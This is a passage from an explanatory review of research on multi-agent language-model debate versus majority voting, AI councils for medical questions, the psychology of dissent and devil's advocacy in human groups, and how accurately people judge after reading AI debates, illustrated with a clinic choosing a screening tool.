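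In the model by Hu and colleagues, the agents' responses depend on a hidden "concept", such as the correct reading of the question. For each possible concept, each agent estimates how likely every response would be and multiplies these probabilities. Suppose the clinic's agents disagree about whether the vendor's accuracy figure covers all patients or only those whose photographs the tool could grade. Two agents assume that it covers everyone and recommend buying, while the third quotes the line that defines the figure and recommends against. If each of the first two responses is twice as likely when the figure covers everyone, and the quotation is ten times as likely when it doesn't, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the third agent. Someone who started out undecided should be 71 per cent sure that the third agent is right, even though it lost the vote.

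The theorem requires a "correct seed", meaning at least one agent's opening response must fit the true concept better than any other. It also assumes that each response depends only on the concept. This second assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, which may repeat the same mistake and have it counted as separate evidence. An invented quotation could also be as persuasive as a real one.

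Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems are compatible because debate neither helps nor hurts when every response carries the same kind of weight, and helps when one response is unusually informative. The mathematics is correct, but it does not establish how often real debates contain such a response or whether the agents recognise it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues put the agents' ability to recognise a good argument into the urn model. After reading the others, each agent also adds balls according to its own critique of what they wrote. Suppose an agent with seven right balls and three wrong ones adds three for the answers it has read and two for its critique. If 90 per cent of the critique's weight goes to the right answer on average, the agent's expected belief rises from 70 to 72.7 per cent. At 70 per cent the critique adds nothing, since it is no better than what the agent already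 believed, and at 50 per cent the expected belief falls to 67.3 per cent. In general, the change in one round is

$$\frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

where $\delta$ is the critique's advantage over the agent's existing belief, in balls (here 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4), $S$ is the number of balls already in the urn and $C$ is the number added in the round.

The urn keeps filling, so the same advantage has less effect in each round. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Accuracy should therefore rise early and then level off or fall. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports much the same pattern in ten teams of mixed models, whose accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after the first exchange of answers and then stayed flat. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents and fall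 slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote, though it jumped again at the tenth round.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the problem in two: some agent has to propose the right answer, and the group then has to recognise it. They write the gain over a vote as

$$G = H R + U I - V L$$

$H$ is the share of questions on which some agent is right but the majority is wrong, $U$ the share on which no agent is right, and $V$ the share on which the majority is right. Debate corrects wrong results at rate $R$ for questions in $H$ and rate $I$ for those in $U$, and it makes right results wrong at rate $L$. If the majority is right on 70 of 100 questions, only a minority is right on 14, and no agent is right on 16, then a debate that corrects 7 of the 14 and 1 of the 16 but makes 5 of the 70 wrong gains three questions overall. If the agents had all made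 the same mistakes, $H$ would be zero and debate could not have made those 7 corrections.

To test whether models recognise good reasoning, Zhao and colleagues removed the stated answers from other agents' explanations. Correct explanations still moved a model further towards the right answer than equally long wrong ones did. Agents that only counted answers wouldn't react this way, so the urn model leaves out the effect of the explanations' content.

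Debate can also eliminate right answers, and a director who sees only the last round cannot tell that this has happened. In one group of four agents, made by slightly altering the weights of Qwen3-4B, the majority was right on 72.3 per cent of 300 questions before the debate, and at least one agent was right on 84.0 per cent. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3 per cent. The majority had improved by four points, but the group had lost the right answer on nearly 8 per cent of the questions.

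### Debate and voting at equal cost

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate improved on single answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Smit and colleagues then found that debate among copies of one model often did no better than a vote on the same budget.

Researchers can count that budget in several ways. Ferreira and colleagues gave each method nine answers: nine independent ones for the vote, or three agents answering in three rounds for the debate. The debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because each agent reread the others' answers, and it took 1.6 times as long. In the first four rows of the table below, the votes used smaller budgets than the debates. In the last four rows, the researchers matched the budgets.

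| Study | Models and questions | Vote | Debate | Vote right | Debate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets | 5 answers | 5 agents, 2 rounds after the first answers | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B, seven sets | 5 answers | 5 agents, 2 rounds after the first answers | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Yoa and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 500 maths problems | 7 answers, 5,200 tokens | 3 agents, 2 rounds, 11,800 tokens | 86.4% | 74.8% |
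| Yoa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, 1,324 harder maths problems | 7 answers, 11,700 tokens | 3 agents, 2 rounds, 29,100 tokens | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, eight sets | 20 answers | 4 agents, scored after round 3 of 5 | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, eight sets | 20 answers | 4 agents, scored after round 3 of 5 | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 small models, four sets | 9 answers | 3 agents, 3 rounds | 84.8% | 84.4% |
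| Ferreira and colleagues | 80 mixed teams, four sets | 9 answers | 3 agents, 3 rounds | 89.4% | 88.4% |

The results from Zhao and colleagues are the best evidence here for debate, but they rest on few questions. With Qwen3-4B, most of debate's lead over voting comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30 per cent and the debate 50. Over the other seven sets, debate led by 0.8 points. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 2.4 points over those seven sets but scored lower than the vote on both sets of maths problems. Zhao and colleagues don't conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

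The September 2026 study by Ferreira and colleagues is much broader. Debate and voting each scored about four points higher than a single agent, which averaged 80.4 per cent. During debate, agents moved from wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse, whereas debate is neutral in the urn model. But voting without discussion did equally well overall, and 2.3 points better on common-sense questions.

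Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may have distorted other comparisons. A debate's transcript grows with every round, and for some models it filled the space available for text, leaving agents no room to answer. The scoring program counted their blank replies as wrong. In one comparison this put debate 1.8 points behind voting, but the difference almost disappeared after the researchers enlarged the space.

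Supporters of debate often recommend mixing different models, and this helped weak models. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points on a set of questions. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a plain vote among the same models. The gain therefore came from mixing models, and debate slightly reduced it. In teams of five agents drawn from four models, however, the two methods scored about the same overall, and debate scored 2.8 points higher on one set of academic questions.

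Giving copies of one model different personalities lowered their average accuracy in debate from 84.4 to 81.9 per cent, and teams with nearly identical personalities did worst. The loss was smaller for more capable models, so a large model that plays five advisers in one chat may not lose accuracy.

Agents can also debate selectively. In the method by Yoa and colleagues, one agent answers first and consults another only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest that it is unsure. On the 500 maths problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this scored 87.2 per cent using about 1,100 tokens, while a vote of seven scored 86.4 per cent using 5,200. Running the method five times and voting on the results scored 88.0 per cent with 5,400 tokens. The leads over the vote of seven are only four and eight problems, but they suggest that debate and voting can work together.

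### Councils that answer medical questions

Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, compared a council of five copies of GPT-4 with a plain majority vote on 325 sample questions from the United States medical licensing exam. When the copies disagreed, another part of the system summarised their reasons, asked a question about the disagreement and had them answer again, repeating this until all five agreed. The council got 308 questions right, while a majority vote on the first answers got 298.

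Most of the improvement came from questions on which a minority was right. In the published breakdown, discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities and turned 2 of 46 right ones wrong. The council never found the right answer to the ten questions that every copy first got wrong, which fits the claim by Zhao and colleagues that an agent has to propose it. The breakdown implies a net gain of eight questions, not ten, but the text mentions only one right majority that became wrong, so the exact benefit is uncertain. The council could also keep answering disputed questions for several rounds, while the vote got only five answers. A vote with more answers might have closed part of the gap.

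In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 written cases of eye disease. They adapted Karpathy's council program to produce diagnoses and treatment plans. The four models in each council, including the chair, ranked the proposals without being shown which model had written each one. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the results against reference answers by eye specialists, but no clinicians scored them.

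| Council | Members' average accuracy | Council's accuracy | Members' harmful answers | Council's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Faster, cheaper models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

Misaghi and colleagues compared each council with its average member but not with a plain vote, so the study can't show that deliberation caused the gains. If three agents were each right 86.5 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 95.0 per cent of the time, almost as often as the council of faster models. Real models share some errors, so an actual vote would probably have been less accurate. The fall in harmful answers is harder to attribute to voting, because voting can select a diagnosis but can't combine four treatment plans. The councils' remaining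 harmful answers were more often omissions, perhaps because the chair dropped advice that only one model had given.

The flagship council included GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest models available in early 2026, though newer ones have since overtaken them. The equal-cost comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and by Ferreira and colleagues used much smaller models. Ferreira and colleagues chose them partly because the strongest models already answer nearly all the questions in standard tests, leaving debate little to improve. The eye cases show a similar limit, since accuracy improved least for the flagship models. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers 7 percentage points less often than the council it was part of, so a clinic that knew this in advance would have done better on that measure by asking only GPT-5.2.

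## The view that dissent is useful because it makes people think

A vote combines people's answers but not the facts behind them. If every member of a group holds a misleading part of the evidence, they can vote unanimously for the wrong option even though together they have enough facts to find the right one. Some psychologists who study human groups think a dissenter can prevent this mistake, even by being wrong. Disagreement delays the decision, and people use the extra time to look at more of the evidence and at options that nobody had favoured.

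Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, sets out this view in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). She argues that a sincere objection leads people to look for more information, consider more alternatives and weigh the points against their own position as well as those for it. She calls this divergent thinking, and says most people overlook it and listen to a dissenter only because the dissenter might be right.

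### How three partners choose the wrong tool

Suppose the clinic's three partners have to choose among three screening tools. Between them they know 15 facts, all equally important. All three partners know nine of the facts, and each also knows two that the others don't.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts all three partners know | 3 for | 2 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against |
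| Facts only the founder knows | 1 against | none | 1 for |
| Facts only the second partner knows | 1 against | none | 1 for |
| Facts only the junior partner knows | 1 against | none | 1 for |
| What each partner sees | 3 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
| What the group knows | 3 for, 3 against | 2 for, 2 against | 4 for, 1 against |

All three partners prefer A and vote for it, although C is clearly the best tool. This situation is called a hidden profile. Very little discussion would reveal that C is better. If the junior partner mentioned her two private facts, each of the others would count three points for A and two against, but three for C and only one against, so both would switch to C.

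She may never mention them. The partners may begin by comparing preferences, find that they agree, and stop. If they do discuss the facts, those that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each partner has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 87.5 per cent of the time, and a private one 50 per cent. People also tend to raise facts that support the option they already prefer, and all six private facts here count against A or in favour of C.

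A partner with doubts may also keep quiet because the other two agree. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong.

In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when the same information was divided among the members.

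People may choose badly even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading information about job candidates and then a written record of a discussion that contained all the facts. Most still missed the best candidate because they judged the new facts in a way that favoured their first preference. At the clinic, all three partners might therefore still choose A after reading a complete and accurate summary.

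### A dissenter who is wrong

To test whether disagreement itself helps, researchers have to separate its effect from the advantage of having a group member who is right. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) did this with groups of three students who chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these points, which made the best candidate look worse than the other three. The researchers asked each student which candidate they preferred, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed.

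| Group before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts. Those that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent, and one of them chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. Groups whose members disagreed, but none of whom preferred the best candidate, also spent more time discussing that candidate, which statistically accounted for their better results. At the clinic, a junior partner who mistakenly preferred B could have the same effect. Her colleagues would have to say why A was better, and while comparing the tools point by point,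 somebody might mention what he knew about C.

However, the evidence that wrong dissent improves decisions is fairly thin. The rise from 7 to 26 per cent reflects success in 2 of 28 groups and 12 of 46, a difference that is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and nearly three-quarters of the groups with wrong dissenters still failed. A member who favoured the right candidate helped much more. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would prefer the best candidate.

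Stasser and Titus had looked for the same benefit in groups of four and had not found it. Groups meant to split two against two, with both sides wrong, succeeded 12 per cent of the time, while groups meant to agree on a wrong option succeeded 24 per cent of the time. Their test may have been poor, because they tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions, by a later estimate that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite.

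The listeners' motives matter too. *The creating force of minority dissent*, a review of research on creativity and innovation, argues that dissent helps when the majority is willing to think hard and cares more about the group's success than about personal gain. The students choosing a pilot knew that one candidate was clearly the best, had to agree unanimously, and could win a music voucher for choosing correctly. Three busy partners who can decide by two votes to one have less reason to listen.

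### Appointing someone to object

A group can't count on having a member who disagrees, so managers have long used procedures that create opposition. In devil's advocacy, part of the group proposes a plan and another part criticises it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. This procedure resembles advocate debate, except that the debaters then decide the question themselves.

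In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or discussion aimed at consensus. The first two procedures led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to work together again. A strategy case has no single right answer, so the results for recommendations and assumptions depend on ratings of quality.

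A later analysis, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did better than their average member had done alone, while consensus groups did not. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two business-game experiments, one with students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry put players in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and this time it was also the procedure they liked most.

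Charles Schwenk combined the laboratory studies in a 1990 meta-analysis. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it as evidence that both procedures improve group decisions, but point out that the procedures also impose structure on the discussion. A group that must write down its assumptions and answer criticism in turn might decide better because of that structure alone. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the evidence on devil's advocacy as mixed and heavily dependent on context, and notes that little of the research was done in working organisations.

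Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on a task with a known best option. Groups that used it made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues expected a smaller benefit where the hidden profile was harder to uncover.

Free discussion is a weak baseline, and appointed dissent does less well when compared with real disagreement. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, in others one member disagreed with the other two, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers checked whether the groups sought mainly information that supported their favoured option.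 Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence partly explained this, presumably because people become less sure when a colleague disagrees and look harder for contrary evidence.

### Why a pretended objection may do less

Nemeth's experiments give the strongest reason to doubt the value of appointed dissenters. In the first, people considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each sat behind a partition and exchanged messages by computer with what seemed to be three other jurors, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Participants favoured low awards, and two of the other jurors agreed with them. The third either also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

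Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had met the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had met the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their initial view.

In their second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) tried to make the devil's advocate more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Some participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, and some knew that she believed them. What they knew about her views made no difference. Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they heard the same arguments from a dissenter whom nobody had appointed.

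Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone they know to be acting, since there is no point in trying to change an actor's mind. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly or measure whether anyone decided better. Thinking of more solutions is useful when a group needs ideas, but the partners need to pick the right tool from three. Participants also read a fixed script, whereas in a real discussion a devil's advocate can respond to what people say and draw out facts.

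These results are compatible with those of Waddell and colleagues, because an appointed objector may be worse than a sincere one but still better than none.

### What an agent without a position can offer

An AI agent assigned to dissent looks like an extreme case of role-play. The partners know it would have argued just as fluently for the other side if they had leaned the other way. If Nemeth is right, they will defend tool A without reconsidering it. Telling them that the model really does prefer another tool may not help either, since the devil's advocate who openly believed her arguments did no better than the others.

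Her experiments don't rule out the possibility that AI dissenters could be useful, however, because the "sincere" dissenter wasn't sincere. In the second experiment, the dissenter was the researchers' accomplice, typing from a script. Her effect depended on how the participants understood her, and people might come to see an agent's objection as more than a performance if the agent behaved differently.

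One way to achieve this is to have the agent answer the question independently, instead of assigning it a side, and object only when it disagrees. Its objection would then be evidence. Suppose the partners are 70 per cent sure that they have made a good choice. If the agent objects to everything, its objection gives them no information, and only its reasons can change their minds. If it objects to 60 per cent of bad choices and 20 per cent of good ones, its objection should reduce their confidence to 44 per cent.

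But this agent may not object when the partners most need it to. If it has read only their group chat, and they have mentioned only the facts they all know, it has seen three points for A and none against. It will then agree with them, whereas an assigned dissenter would at least object.

Another reply is that an agent can present a member's sincere objection as its own, as in *Amplifying Minority Voices*. The member avoids the loss of standing that a human devil's advocate can suffer. Her colleagues get her information, but they don't know that one of them holds the view, so they may discount it as they would any other machine-made objection. They have some reason to do so, because the agent makes up a counterargument when nobody has sent one. The clinic could label messages that come from a partner, but with only three partners, the others would soon work out who had sent them.

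Supporters can also argue that conviction matters less when the group already has the facts it needs. The agent might ask each partner, "What do you know about tool C that nobody has mentioned?" This can work even if nobody believes that the agent prefers C. The argument fits the finding that dissenters who were wrong still helped by getting groups to talk about the best candidate. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that people may hear the facts and still judge them by their first preference, and asking the question doesn't solve that problem.

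An agent might also have some of the qualities that make human dissenters effective. Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990), in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, found that only consistent minorities improved other people's recall of information, and an agent can keep the same position throughout a long meeting. According to O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, dissent can stimulate thought even when the group doesn't value the dissenter, so an agent wouldn't have to be liked. They still maintain that the dissent should be authentic.

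Nemeth approves of one substitute for a real dissenter. In her Behavioral Scientist interview, she describes an investment firm where, after deciding to buy a stock, staff spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. She says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent". An agent could write such a case in a minute, but the benefit she describes comes from the thinking people do while writing and defending it. The partners might gain more by writing the case against tool A themselves and having the agent question them.

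## Whether people judge more accurately after reading a debate

If opposing advocates help people find the truth, people should answer more accurately after reading a debate than before it, and more accurately than people who have heard only one side. Researchers have tested this with AI debaters and several hundred human judges, and found that accuracy rises after a debate. But it might also rise after a second look at the question or a talk with one competent adviser, and the evidence on how debate compares with these is less clear.

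### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments with hard questions about long passages. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage saw an argument for the right answer and an argument for a wrong one, both written by people who had read it. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, and a second round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

Longer debates helped judges more. In a study by Michael and colleagues, debaters quoted from a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judge in a 2024 study, but they used AI debaters. Their human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues.

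When the judge can't see the story, a debate helps partly because its quotations tell the judge what happened. Two opponents have reason to quote lines that a single consultant would leave out. This benefit may not extend to someone like the clinic director, who could open the trial report herself but lacks the training to understand it.

### Claims about COVID-19

To find judges who already had strong opinions, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and picked 68. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

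A judge first marked the claim true or false and stated how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued opposite sides for three rounds. The judge could question either debater and then answered again. Both debaters could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not read the pages and had to rely on what the debaters said about them. In the consultancy sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a randomly assigned answer.

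| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Each overall figure covers 448 sessions.

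The researchers describe the benefit as greatest for mainstream judges, who were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. But debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gap arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Even that difference is uncertain, since one as large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

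Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25, and the judges did better than that only after a debate, and only slightly. They were still overconfident after both, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure.

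The design favours debate in one way. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited back for the debates 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful than the full group, and they had practised. Their first answers were only about two points more accurate, but resisting a bad argument is a different skill from knowing facts about COVID-19, and careful judges might well have resisted a consultant better too.

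### Little-known science and an unlucky start

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. They ran five experiments with 507 people, although the published group sizes add up to 493. The questions were about ten developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers gave the models no text to work from, so the models' advantage over the judge was greater knowledge.

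One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the ban shut it out of profitable routes. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Readers who have heard of Concorde can tell that this reply is wrong, but the rest must decide which debater is making things up.

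Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Only the first change is statistically significant.

The debate group started ten points lower, however, and below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. A group that starts below 50 per cent will improve if the debate only makes people doubt their first answers and guess again. The debate group may also have started low by bad luck. Across all the human groups, first answers were right 48.5 per cent of the time, so this group might have done somewhat better on a second try without a debate.

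Guessing can't explain the whole rise in accuracy. Of the 92 people, 23 changed their answers. If those changes had been unrelated to which answer was correct, about 13 or 14 would have been corrections and 9 or 10 new mistakes, for a net gain of about four. Instead, 19 were corrections and 4 were mistakes, a net gain of 15. If all 92 had guessed their final answers, about 46 would have been right, but 53 were.

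Two other groups also read a debate and answered again on their own before discussing the question with others. Their results give a steadier estimate.

| Group | People | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
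| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The three gains were 16, 11 and 4 points, and the paper's headline result is the largest. The groups together gained ten points, which is a better estimate of the effect than 16. They started near 50 per cent, so drift towards guessing can't explain the gain. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 58 to 25 less than once in a thousand times.

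It is less certain whether people judge more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this for human judges. In a simple comparison, 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four if the two formats were equally effective. With all 324 debate readers included, the figure is about one time in nine. Comparing changes in accuracy instead of final scores would make debate look better, but it would count the low starting accuracy of the 92 debate readers in debate's favour.

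Neither experiment included people who simply answered twice. Such a group would show how much of the improvement comes from thinking again.

### Protecting right answers

Both experiments show a pattern that isn't visible in the final scores. The published percentages can be used to calculate how many wrong answers people corrected and how many right ones they gave up.

| Questions | What people read | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
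|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultant | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Little-known science | Debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Little-known science | Consultant | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People corrected their mistakes about as often after a consultancy as after a debate, perhaps slightly more often. The advantage of debate was that far fewer people abandoned a right answer. This pattern appeared in two experiments with different debaters, questions and kinds of judge, which makes it more convincing than the final score from either experiment.

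A consultant who argues for the truth corrects people without an opponent, but one who argues for a falsehood can talk people out of the truth. This happened in about half of the COVID-19 sessions in which a consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who was initially right. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer. Debate's advantage in preserving right answers was largest among unsure judges. Rahman and colleagues found that judges whose initial confidence was 40 per cent or lower abandoned 12 per cent of their right answers after a debate and 41 per cent after a consultancy.

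Debate was less effective at overcoming a mistaken general belief. Carro and colleagues asked people a broad question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, before asking a specific one. In the group that only read a debate, people who got the broad question wrong improved their accuracy on the specific question from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among those who got the broad question right rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent.

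People's confidence rose from 58 to 68 per cent after a debate. With a consultant, it rose from 57 to 73 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, more confident people were more likely to be right. Accuracy was 74.0 per cent among those at least 75 per cent confident, compared with 61.3 per cent among everyone. But people who were at least 85 per cent confident were still overconfident, as they were right 75 per cent of the time.

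### Whether the lesson carries over

A person who learns from a debate that Concorde flew passengers should find other questions about supersonic aircraft easier. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

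Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the new one after it. The second figure is close to the 57.6 per cent in the main experiment, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit transfers, but this is weak evidence. With so few people, 58.4 per cent is not reliably better than guessing, and the true gap between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The second question may also have been easier than the first.

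### Voting and talking it over

A clinic with several partners could ask more than one of them to read the same debate. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by sorting people's existing answers into 72 groups of three. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it, compared with 65.3 per cent for confidence-weighted votes. If three people were each right 61.3 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 66.7 per cent of the time. The actual groups did worse than that, presumably because the same arguments misled all three members.

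Discussing the debate with other readers did not make people more accurate. The 127 people in the discussion experiment met in chat rooms of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent. But everyone in a room had read the same debate, so they had no separate pieces of evidence to share.

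In the mixed groups, each person joined two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and each model argued for one of the two statements. The researchers didn't tell people who or what the others in the chat were. Human accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, or three more right answers among 105 people, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose again, from 71 to 76 per cent.

### AI models as judges

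If AI models could judge debates well, a clinic's partners might not have to read the debates themselves. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models that were weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
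| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. A debate could give the larger models little new information. The small models favoured whichever side came first. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the true side came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Much of Llama's decline in accuracy came from the order of the sides, although averaging over both orders makes it look as though false arguments persuaded it.

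The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or a wrong general belief, to imitate people who start out mistaken. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. When that belief was wrong, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, whereas people with wrong general beliefs improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the people, and its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that keeps its belief may just be giving more weight to the first instruction.

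Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and had it judge debates. When the debaters could read the profile too, GPT-4o was right after 78.5 per cent of debates, compared with 69.8 per cent without a profile and 70.1 per cent for the participants themselves. It isn't clear why giving a model people's beliefs, half of them sceptical, should make it more accurate, and the other experiment found no such benefit across its models.

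### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues then put AI judges into panels where some members held the right general belief and others held the wrong one. Discussion helped only the panels that mixed models and personas, apparently because copies of one model tend to adopt the majority view.

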